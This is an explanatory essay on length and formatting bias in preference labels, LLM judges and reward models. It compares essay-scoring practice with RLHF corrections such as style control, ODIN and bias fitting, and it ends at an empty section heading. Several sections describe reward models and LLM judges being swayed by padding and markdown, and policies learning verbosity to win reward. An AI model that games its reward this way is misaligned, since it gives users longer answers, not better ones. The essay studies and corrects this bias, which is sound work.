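A developer could add a target length to each prompt and discard answers that miss it before labellers see them. Labellers would then have to choose between answers for reasons other than length. But most chatbot users don't state a length, and these labels would not show when 150 words is better than 50.

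A reward model trained only on pairs of equal length gets no evidence about how to weigh length. It could give length a large positive weight, a large negative weight or none, and fit the labels equally well. It would be safer to include some answers that are too long or too short for the request and have labellers mark them down.

### Sample essays and rater training

Raters learn a scoring scale from sample essays that experts have already marked. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2022) advises testers to choose samples at each score point that differ in vocabulary, grammar, length and approach. If every high-scoring sample is long, raters may conclude that a good essay has to be long.

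Suitable samples are rare because few good essays are short and few poor ones are long. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' sample, fewer than one in ten of the essays that scored a 4 were short. An AI developer can ask a language model to write short, good answers and long, bad ones, but the developer has to specify the length. Otherwise the better answers will usually be longer, as they were in JudgmentBench.

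After studying the samples, raters take a test, which McClellan (2010) describes in *Constructed-Response Scoring*. They mark a set of responses with known scores, and those who don't match the scores closely enough get more training and one more attempt. A rater who fails twice can't score during that shift. Those who pass take the test again before every shift.

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite Bejar's suggestion that training raters on samples of varied length at each score level could weaken their tendency to reward length. Studies have found a slightly stronger link between length and scores among experienced raters, but this doesn't refute the suggestion, because those studies compared raters with different amounts of experience, not raters trained on different sets of samples. A more basic problem is that training teaches raters to reproduce the experts' marks, so if the experts reward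 length, well-trained raters will too.

Practice could also focus on the essays that cause mistakes. Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016), in *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, found that length and variety of vocabulary together explained 25 per cent of the variance in how easily raters matched expert scores. They suggest using this result to train and monitor raters.

A qualifying test for preference labellers could include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, so that anyone who always chose the longer answer would fail. It would also need an equal number of pairs in which the longer answer is better, or labellers could pass by always choosing the shorter one.

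### Separate marks for separate qualities

Analytic scoring should let a rater mark an essay down for its spelling without marking down its argument, but halo effects make this less effective. One possible remedy is to have a different person mark each trait. The equivalent with a language model is to request each mark in a separate call, so that the model's other marks aren't in its context.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested scoring each competency in a separate call, using practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that marks five competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's marks for different competencies, after removing the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and each competency's difficulty. When six of the cheaper models used separate calls, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with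 decreases for five of the six.

The lower correlation means the marks were more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Each call still included the whole essay, so a judge biased towards long texts could have raised all five marks. The measure is also unstable. For the same human raters on another set of essays, it ranged from .00 to .26 in one analysis and from .36 to .59 in another.

NVIDIA applied analytic scoring to chatbot answers in its HelpSteer datasets, the first of which appeared in 2023. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these ratings predicts all five, and the developer decides how to combine them. NVIDIA gave verbosity a negative weight in one of its reward models. This can offset a length bias, but the right weight depends on how much verbosity raised the helpfulness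 ratings, which the developer can't determine from the ratings alone.

A written rubric can make the criteria more specific, but training against one can also lengthen answers when most criteria reward adding something. Small changes in a rubric's wording also matter. When Sunkavalli had judges score essays with a paraphrased rubric, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe hardly changed on Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of .89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed more on English essays (.56). A developer who relies on an LLM judge should therefore try several wordings of its rubric before trusting the labels.

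### A second rater

Two ETS raters scored each of the TOEFL essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues used. If the scores differed by one point, ETS took the average, and if they differed by two or more, a third rater scored the essay. In *The Quest for Consistency*, the scoring company Measurement Incorporated recommends scoring every response twice and resolving all disagreements if accuracy is the main goal. NVIDIA used a similar procedure for HelpSteer2. At least three annotators rated each answer, and up to two more rated it when the first three disagreed widely about its helpfulness.

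Second raters reduce random error, but as McClellan warns, "Raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way." With preference labels, adding labellers can even increase the effect of a shared bias, for example when two answers are equally good and each labeller, working independently, chooses the longer one 60 per cent of the time.

| Procedure | How often the longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| One labeller decides | 60% |
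| Two labellers choose, and a third settles disagreements | 65% |
| Two labellers choose, and the developer keeps only pairs on which they agree | 69% |

In the second row, the first two labellers both choose the longer answer 36 per cent of the time and disagree 48 per cent of the time. The third labeller chooses the longer answer in 60 per cent of the disagreements, which adds 29 percentage points to the 36. In the last row, the labellers both choose the longer answer 36 per cent of the time and both choose the shorter one 16 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they choose the longer answer 69 per cent of the time.

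Keeping only the pairs on which labellers agree also makes real differences in quality clearer. If all labellers follow the same Bradley–Terry model, this filtering doubles every reward gap, whether it comes from quality or length. The ranking of answers and the importance of length relative to quality stay the same. A developer can avoid exaggerating the gaps by recording the share of labellers who chose each answer instead of only the winner.

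### Checks hidden in the work

Testing companies mix responses with known scores into a rater's ordinary work. McClellan calls these validity responses. At least two experts independently verify each known score, and the responses are not labelled as checks. A rater who gives a wrong score meets with the scoring leader, who then reviews more of the rater's work. If the problem continues, the company can remove the rater, cancel the rater's scores and have other people rescore those responses.

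Unlike double marking, validity responses test raters against a standard that doesn't depend on their colleagues. But experts choose these responses because they are clear examples of a score, so borderline cases are missing. A preference labeller who relies on length only when two answers seem equally good could pass every such check.

A better set of checks would vary quality and length separately. Fleckenstein and colleagues did this for essays with a three-by-three design, which a developer could adapt to pairs as follows.

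1. Choose 180 questions with answers that anyone can check. For each one, write a reference answer of about 150 words and a second answer, the target.
2. Make the target about 75, 150 or 300 words long. The short version states the same facts more tightly, and the long version repeats them in other words.
3. Make the target worse by putting a serious factual error in it, or better by putting the error in the reference answer. For equal quality, leave both answers correct.
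4. Use 20 questions for each of the nine combinations, put the two answers in random order, and scatter the pairs through the labeller's work.

The errors determine which answer is better, so the comparison doesn't depend on an expert's taste. That dependence was the weak point of the experiment on trainee teachers. The table shows invented results for one labeller, as the percentage of pairs in which they chose the target.

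| Quality of the target | Target half as long | Same length | Target twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Equal | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Better | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 62% |

The length effect is the average for long targets minus the average for short ones, which is 62 − 40 = 22 percentage points. The quality effect is the average of the bottom quality row minus the average of the top one, which is 83 − 18 = 65 points. This labeller responds mostly to quality, but length has about a third as much influence.

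The middle row gives the same measure that Soumik used for LLM judges. When quality is equal, this labeller chooses the longer answer 65 per cent of the time and the shorter one 35 per cent, so b is 0.30. When the target is better, the labeller already chooses 75 per cent of the short targets, so there is little room for an increase. The smaller gap of 15 points between long and short targets therefore doesn't mean that the labeller cares less about length there.

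Converting the percentages to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes most of this ceiling effect. The length effect is then 1.35 for worse targets, 1.24 for equal ones and 1.10 for better ones, with an average of 1.23. Going from 75 to 300 words doubles the length twice, so each doubling adds about 0.6 to an answer's reward in the Bradley–Terry model. By the same calculation, a serious error lowers the reward by about 1.6, so for this labeller, doubling an answer's length offsets more than a third of the penalty for a serious error.

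With 20 pairs in each cell, the margin of error for the 22-point effect is about 15 points, so even 180 checks give only a rough estimate of one labeller's bias. If one pair in twenty were a check, the labeller would need to judge 3,600 pairs to complete the set. A developer could estimate a group's average bias much sooner by giving each labeller part of the set.

The long targets are padded by design, so a labeller who dislikes wasted words will have a negative length effect, which may be reasonable. The test doesn't show how labellers treat extra length that adds useful detail. Measuring that would need another set of pairs, in which the longer answer contains facts the user would want.

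Testing companies also mix old responses in with new ones to see whether standards have drifted. Sunkavalli found that a new version of an LLM judge can mark quite differently from the old one. In five comparisons between older and newer models, average scores moved by 19 to 133 points on ENEM's 1,000-point scale. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A developer could rerun its check pairs in the same way whenever its judge changes.

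### Statistical models of severity

Some raters are harsher than others even after training. Testers can correct for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each text and the severity of each rater together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the formula as

log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

P_nijk is the probability that rater j gives text n the mark k on quality i, such as coherence. The left side is the log-odds of that mark against the one just below it. On the right, θ_n is the quality of the text, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on quality i, ρ_j is the rater's severity, and τ_jk is how reluctant rater j is to move up to mark k.

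Suppose that θ_n − δ_i − τ_jk equals 1 and a rater must choose between two neighbouring marks. A rater of average severity (ρ_j = 0) has a 73 per cent chance of giving the higher mark, while a harsh rater (ρ_j = 1) has a 50 per cent chance. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, it can adjust for who marked a text. This works only if raters mark enough of the same texts. If a group marks texts that nobody else sees, its low marks could be due to harsh raters or poor texts.

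Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest average rating of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

I am cautious about the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered the marks of every source. The researchers, who call the study a proof of concept, also fitted the model separately for each source, so the adjusted scores may not share a scale.

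Preference labels don't need correcting for severity, because a labeller's severity, ρ_j, cancels out when they compare two answers, but a length bias remains. If every rater rewards length, the standard model includes the extra marks in θ_n, the quality of the text. The model would need a separate length term for each labeller to detect differences in length bias, and only something like the check pairs could show how much of the average length effect is a mistake.

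Severity matters when an LLM judge scores answers instead of choosing between them. Twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study marked the same 977 essays, and their averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have missed most of the difference in severity. If one judge scores the first answer in a pair and another scores the second, the answer scored by the more lenient judge could win for that reason alone.

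Sunkavalli also tried correcting each judge using essays that people had scored. Subtracting the judge's average error on 100 such essays reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result more stable but didn't remove the error. A separate correction for length might similarly remove an average bias but not a judge's mistakes about particular answers.

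Other researchers have begun to use these methods to study LLM judges. Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate a judge's consistency across prompts from its agreement with people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) stresses that a measurement should not depend on who the raters are, and that data that don't fit the Rasch model may reveal a problem with the raters, the questions or the construct.

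### Combining people and programs

Zhang describes two main ways to combine a human score with a program's. In the first, which ETS used for TOEFL essays in 2013, the final score is a weighted average of the two. In the second, then in use for the GRE, the program's score is only a check on the human score and doesn't count towards the result. In both cases, another human rater scores the essay if the two scores differ by more than a set threshold.

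We have to interpret disagreements between a person and a program differently from disagreements between two people. ETS's guide explains that if a company assigns essays to raters at random, differences between two raters can be related to the kind of candidate only by chance. But differences between a person and a program can be systematic, as they were for GRE candidates from mainland China. A developer that uses both people and an LLM judge could therefore check whether their disagreements depend on length or layout, as well as how often they disagree.

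Using a biased program only as a check can still change the labels. Suppose that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, an LLM judge does so 80 per cent of the time, and their choices are independent. The developer accepts a person's choice if the judge agrees and otherwise lets a second person decide. The first person and the judge both choose the longer answer 48 per cent of the time and disagree 44 per cent of the time. The second person chooses the longer answer in 60 per cent of the disagreements, so the final label favours it 74 per cent of the time. The share rises because most choices of the shorter answer go to a second person, while most choices of the longer one are accepted immediately.

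A developer could limit this effect by also sending a random sample of agreed pairs to a second person. The developer could also have people review the cases the judge finds difficult, but those may not be the ones on which people need help. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human and LLM ratings of 1,600 summaries. They called a rating task hard for a group if the group's ratings were far from what a Rasch model predicted. Between three human experts and the seven larger LLM judges, estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of .69, but estimates of difficulty had a correlation of only .09. With all the raters included, LLM judges had more trouble than people in judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble with coherence.

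Agreement with people is therefore not enough to justify an automated scorer. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) conclude that generative AI needs more supporting evidence than human raters or feature-based programs do, partly because its scores may be inconsistent. ETS's guide recommends examining what information a scoring program uses and checking that it doesn't give high scores to nonsense. A similar check for an LLM judge would include padded answers and answers with needless formatting.

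### Instructions, matched pairs and a common format

The easiest change is to tell labellers to ignore length, but evidence from essay marking suggests this may not work. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling lowered the grades that trainee teachers gave, even though the researchers had told them to grade only the content.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used a standard prompt that told LLM judges not to let the length of a response influence their evaluation. They also tested judges on 23 answers padded with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time. These models are old, and without a comparison using the same prompt minus the instruction,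 the test doesn't show whether the instruction helped. But the instruction didn't stop two of the three judges from usually preferring the padded answer.

Developers can also choose pairs in which length can't predict the label, either by matching the two answers on length or by balancing the dataset so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time. Unlike matching, balancing gives a reward model some evidence that length doesn't matter. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing at each difference in length, along with several changes to training. These measures reduced the growth in length, but worked better on some datasets than on others.

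Balancing can also remove useful information. If longer answers win 600 of 1,000 pairs, the developer has to drop 200 of those wins. If the longer answers won because they were more complete, the remaining pairs understate the value of detail.

The equivalent for layout is to convert both answers to one format before anyone compares them. The format should be easy to read, since Russell and Tao's imitation handwriting tired the raters' eyes. A developer could have a program strip out headings and bold type, or ask a language model to rewrite both answers as plain prose. Rewriting may add or remove content, so someone would need to check that the facts are unchanged. Labellers would also lose the benefit of lists that make an answer easier to use, as one did for the cycling route.

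The version the reward model sees also matters. If labellers read plain text but the reward model trains on the original answers, it can still learn to reward lists, because better answers may happen to contain more of them. If the reward model sees only plain text, both in training and when scoring new answers, layout can't affect the reward directly. But then the policy wouldn't learn from the labels when a list is useful, and the developer would have to teach it that separately.

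## Statistical and training corrections for length and style

A developer with a million labels may not be able to afford to collect a second set more carefully. It can instead estimate how much length and layout influenced the labels it has, then remove that influence from a ranking, the training data or the reward model. Each correction depends on an assumption about how much of the influence is undeserved.

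### Adjusting a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, introduced "style control" in 2024. It adds terms for surface differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sA − sB) + b·L + c·M]))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, L is the difference in length between their answers, and M is the difference in markdown. Arena's version had separate markdown terms for headings, lists and bold type. A regression on all the votes estimates the strengths together with b and c, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

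Suppose we compare models X and Y 1,000 times. In 800 comparisons, X's answer is twice as long as Y's, and X wins 64 per cent of the time. In the other 200, the answers are equally long, and X wins 45 per cent of the time. The two answers never differ in their use of Markdown. The variable L is 1 when X's answer is twice as long and 0 when the lengths are equal.

1. X wins 512 + 90 = 602 comparisons, so the uncorrected ranking puts X first.
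2. At equal length, the log-odds of a win for X are ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. This is sX − sY.
3. When X's answer is twice as long, the log-odds are ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58. The length coefficient b is therefore 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78.
4. The corrected ranking puts Y first, because X would win only 45 per cent of comparisons at equal length.

The correction assumes the two groups of comparisons differ only in length. If X writes long answers mainly to technical questions, and is better than Y at those, the regression attributes some of X's skill to length. The correction also removes any credit X earned by including more useful detail. If X's answers had been twice as long every time, these votes could not have separated strength from length, and b would have had to be estimated from other models' comparisons.

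Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies a similar regression to the verdicts of an LLM judge. The judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model on a fixed set of prompts. The regression predicts how often the model would have won if the lengths had been equal. Dubois and colleagues reported that the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from .94 to .98. Arena's voters also preferred longer answers, so the improvement suggests that the judge's preference for them was even stronger.

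LMArena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025. Researchers still commonly report AlpacaEval results both with and without the length correction. Neither adjustment changes the underlying votes, so a developer that trains on them still has to deal with the bias.

### Removing length from the reward

The simplest correction to a reward model is a length penalty, which subtracts a constant times the answer's length from its reward. ODIN, a more elaborate method from 2024, trains the reward model to produce two outputs, one correlated with length and one uncorrelated with it. The developer discards the first output before training the policy. Both methods assume that the bias is linear, so every extra 50 tokens adds the same undeserved reward.

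*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different relationship between length and reward. In their reward model, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

A straight line fits this badly. Suppose, for example, that each token adds 0.02 points up to 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, and the developer subtracts 0.01 points for every token.

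| Length in tokens | Undeserved reward | Penalty | Bias left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty is too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones, so a 100-token answer still has an unfair advantage over a 50-token one, and a 300-token answer is now at an unfair disadvantage to both.

Zhao and colleagues let a second network learn the shape of the curve. It has only about 6,400 parameters and sees nothing but the answer's length. Training has three stages:

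1. For 480 steps, the reward model trains on preference pairs in the usual way and picks up the length bias.
2. For 240 steps, the small network learns to predict the reward from length alone.
3. For the last 218 steps, the two networks take turns. The reward model trains to fit the preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and the small network keeps updating its curve.

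In the third stage, the reward model minimises

−log P(preferred answer wins) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where r is the reward, r̂ is the small network's prediction, and ρ is the correlation between them across a batch of answers. The first term keeps the reward model faithful to the labels, and the second penalises any reward that length could have predicted.

The table gives the reward models' accuracy on held-out human choices, for two base models.

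| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The correction hardly changed overall accuracy, but it spread the errors much more evenly. When the Qwen reward model chose the best of eight answers, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 68.3 to 72.6 per cent and cut the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. Direct preference optimisation on labels from the corrected model shortened answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the win rate.

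The curve itself contributed little to this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced only the small network with a straight line and repeated the best-of-eight test, the win rate was 71.7 per cent, 0.9 points below the full method. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference could easily be chance. A polynomial curve did worse than no correction, at 67.1 per cent. Although a straight line describes the bias poorly, penalising the correlation during training seems to matter more than finding the right shape.

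The procedure was also faster than ordinary training, taking 32 minutes per epoch instead of 43, because the small network's updates replaced some of the reward model's slower ones. But Zhao and colleagues say that zero correlation between length and reward may not be the right target, because people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

### Adding pairs that separate length from content

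A developer can also change the training data so that length no longer helps predict the label. One way is to balance the dataset by discarding pairs. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) adds new pairs instead.

One correction began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to produce about 945,000 new comparisons. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. Others made the content worse without changing the length, for example by replacing details with wrong information or removing them. A classifier then checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

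Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-word answer, A, to a 100-word answer, B. The researchers shorten A to about 100 words without changing its meaning and ask the reward model again. If it now prefers B, length must have tipped the first decision. They treated a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference, which happened in 47 per cent of pairs. The corrected training data then included two kinds of example:

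- B is better than the shortened version of A, which has the same length as B.
- A is better than a 300-word version of A with worse content.

The first kind of label is questionable. A reversal shows that the reward model relied on length, but not that the person who chose A did. If that person preferred A's content, the new label is wrong. The labels meant to correct the reward model also come from a reward model's preferences.

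Kim and colleagues tested reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The uncorrected model matched people's choices in 25 per cent of these pairs and the corrected one in 49 per cent, so the correction removed a strong bias towards longer answers but left the model no better than chance. On the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the correction lowered accuracy from 72 to 49 per cent. Average accuracy across the benchmark was 49 per cent before the correction and 51 per cent after it, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

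The trained policies did much better than these figures would suggest. The table shows how they fared against Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval.

| Reward used to train the policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Uncorrected reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Reward model corrected with added pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

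Short answers alone can't explain the result in the last row, because the ODIN policy wrote shorter ones and lost far more often. The added pairs must have taught the reward model something about quality that RewardBench didn't detect, perhaps by showing it many damaged versions of otherwise similar answers. All these policies had only 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would gain as much.

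The extent of the retraining also mattered. When Kim and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred stayed at 25 per cent.

### Teaching the reward model about requested lengths

A reward model that ignores the prompt can't detect when an answer is too long. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by shuffling prompts so that reward models judged answers against the wrong ones. One model agreed with human choices 63.9 per cent of the time with the original prompts and 64.4 per cent with the shuffled ones. After the shuffle, all six models chose the same answer as before in at least 85 per cent of pairs. People had chosen the longer answer 60 per cent of the time in this dataset, so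 a model could do almost as well by always choosing the longer one.

The reward models were also no better than chance at identifying which of two answers followed an instruction such as "150 words or less". Adding length instructions to the training prompts and labelling the compliant answer as better quickly taught the models to do this, but made them worse at judging content.

Cai and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and compared two prompts. If x and x′ are prompts and y is the answer, their version of the Bradley–Terry formula is

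P(x suits y better than x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x′,y)]))

Suppose someone asks how a heat pump works, and the labeller prefers a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. Adding "in 150 words or less" to the question produces two new training examples:

- The 200-word answer should get a higher reward with the original question, because it breaks the new limit.
- The 120-word answer should get a higher reward with the limit, because it satisfies an extra requirement.

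The same answer appears on both sides of each comparison. Its length alone can't predict the label, so the reward model has to compare the length with the request. The method needs no rewritten answers, so it takes far fewer resources than generating hundreds of thousands of them.

The researchers tested how well reward models judged content, using pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in another. A model that always chose the longer answer would score 50 per cent. Uncorrected reward models scored between 54 and 61 per cent, ODIN between 56 and 68, and the new method between 70 and 73. When used with direct preference optimisation, the method raised one Llama model's win rate against its own starting version from 43 to 64 per cent and made its answers 17 per cent shorter.

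The gains were smaller with reinforcement learning. The best policy won 49 per cent of comparisons with its starting model, while the policy trained on an uncorrected reward won 40 per cent. The best policy improved on the starting model only if some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

Both kinds of new example are necessary. When Cai and colleagues used only the first kind, the reward model learned to give lower rewards whenever a prompt contained a length limit, even if the answer met it. Accuracy on content then fell almost to the uncorrected level. The experiment doesn't show why learning about stated lengths also reduces bias on prompts that state none. The researchers propose that a model which recognises length explicitly relies on it less as an implicit shortcut, but they didn't test that mechanism directly.

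### When a longer answer is better

Most users don't state a length, but they want longer answers to some questions than to others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that ODIN and data balancing suppress the effect of length equally for every prompt. They argue that a user may want a full answer when asking for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, but probably wants only a sentence or two when asking what makes garlic spicy.

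To show the harm, they trained reward models on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset in which Singhal and colleagues had found strong length bias. The table shows their failure rates converted to accuracy.

| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62% | 81% | 36% |
| Balanced data | 59% | 56% | 63% |
| ODIN | 58% | 55% | 61% |
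| Adaptive method | 63% | 70% | 53% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive", which is misleading because they chose the label only on the basis that the preferred answer was longer, whatever the prompt asked for. They treat the fall in accuracy on these pairs from 81 to about 55 per cent as evidence of overcorrection. But some of the preferences may reflect length bias, and a successful correction should lose accuracy on those pairs.

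The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed useful information, but measuring accuracy also means assuming that every label is correct. Testing the objection properly would require independent judges to sort the prompts by how much detail each prompt needs, before anyone sees the answers.

The adaptive method itself is sensible. It calculates

reward = quality(x,y) + w(x) × length score(x,y)

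The quality score is trained to be uncorrelated with length, and the length score is trained to follow it closely. The reward is the quality score plus the length score multiplied by a weight that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the longer of two answers has a quality score 0.4 lower and a length score 1 higher. With a weight of 0.1, the shorter answer wins by 0.3, and with a weight of 0.6, the longer one wins by 0.2. The extra calculation makes the reward model only 0.75 per cent slower.

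Policies trained with the adaptive reward wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the uncorrected reward and 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37 per cent of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 28 per cent, and the rest were ties. ODIN's policy won 28 per cent and lost 31, and the balanced-data policy won 25 and lost 45. The balanced-data policy averaged 125 tokens, well below the starting model, so balancing the data probably overcorrected for length.

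The gain in accuracy did not carry over to other models. With Llama 3 8B, the adaptive reward model was right 63.3 per cent of the time and the uncorrected one 64.5 per cent. With Vicuna 13B, the figures were 62.9 and 63.3 per cent. The adaptive method still beat balancing and ODIN with both models, so it seems to lose less information than they do, but not to be reliably more accurate than an uncorrected model.

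Because the weight comes from the same labels, it can also learn a different bias for each topic. If labellers are easily impressed by long medical answers, the method will learn to favour long answers to medical questions. It also can't adapt to individuals, even though Chen and colleagues found in PRISM that people differ in how much length they want.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more limited goal, requiring only that verbosity never make a wrong answer beat a right one. Rewards may otherwise vary with length. The paper measures this on mathematics questions with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The researchers use a simple classifier, called a probe, to find where the reward model represents length internally, then remove that signal. They report that this closes the gap without lowering ordinary accuracy. The goal is clear for mathematics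 because the answers can be checked, but for advice about a difficult conversation, a developer would first have to decide which answer is right.

### Better prompts for LLM judges

Developers who use an LLM judge for labels can change its prompt without training anything. Soumik compared nine ways of prompting or combining judges, using the five models whose preference for markdown varied widely. The most successful method had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeat this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie.

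The table shows agreement with the correct or human-preferred verdict on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers that people compared. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
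| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. Reversing the order probably caused much of the harm. When Soumik added only the reversal to the plain prompt, every judge did worse on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11 points. A judge that gives the right verdict in one order and the wrong one in the other ends up with a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on either benchmark, which makes it the safer choice, though its gain on MT-Bench was large only for Claude.

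The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but Claude's style bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only agreement would have concluded that the labels were much better and might then have trained a policy to use even more markdown. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias in both Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini), but both judges still strongly preferred markdown. No method reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

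Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format or telling judges to ignore formatting. Neither was among the nine methods, so the study gives no evidence of how well they work.

### Training judges on attractive wrong answers

Training can change a judge more than prompting can. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to resist twelve biases, including biases towards length, attractive formatting and a confident tone. They had GPT-4o write extra answers for ordinary preference pairs, each with subtle errors and one of these features. GPT-4o then checked whether the original preferred answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9 per cent of examples that failed.

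For reward models, they replaced the usual loss with

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + sum of exp(s⁻/τ) over all rejected answers)]

where s⁺ is the preferred answer's score, s⁻ is a rejected answer's score, and τ controls how heavily training penalises close competitors. With one rejected answer and τ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With several, the preferred answer has to beat them all at once, including the ones with attractive surfaces.

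Judges that write out their reasoning were instead trained on about 100 worked examples of each bias, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after they added a misleading feature.

| Judge | Ordinary training | Training with attractive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% |
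| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written reasoning | 20.7% | 10.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the new answers rather than the new loss. Training on them with a more conventional loss reduced the Qwen reward model's rate from 33.3 to 14.4 per cent, while changing the loss alone reduced it only to 30.4. Any decline on other tests was fairly small. Agreement on JudgeBench, a test with difficult but checkable answers, fell by 2.6 points for the Qwen reward model and 4.0 for the Llama one, while results on RewardBench rose slightly.

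The corrected judges may have learned to penalise the features instead of ignoring them. For most surface cues, the researchers removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. An unbiased judge should be equally accurate before and after this change. The corrected Llama reward model was right 77.2 per cent of the time before the change and 83.7 per cent afterwards, and the other two corrected judges improved by about five points. The rewriting may have made some of the worse answers easier to reject, but ordinary training lowered accuracy on the same altered pairs.

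A model could easily learn this from the training data, because GPT-4o added the features only to wrong answers. Testing labellers only on pairs in which the shorter answer is better has the same fault. The researchers' measure can't detect the problem because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong. Adding correct answers with good formatting, firm wording and useful extra detail should make the training fairer.

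### Comparing the methods

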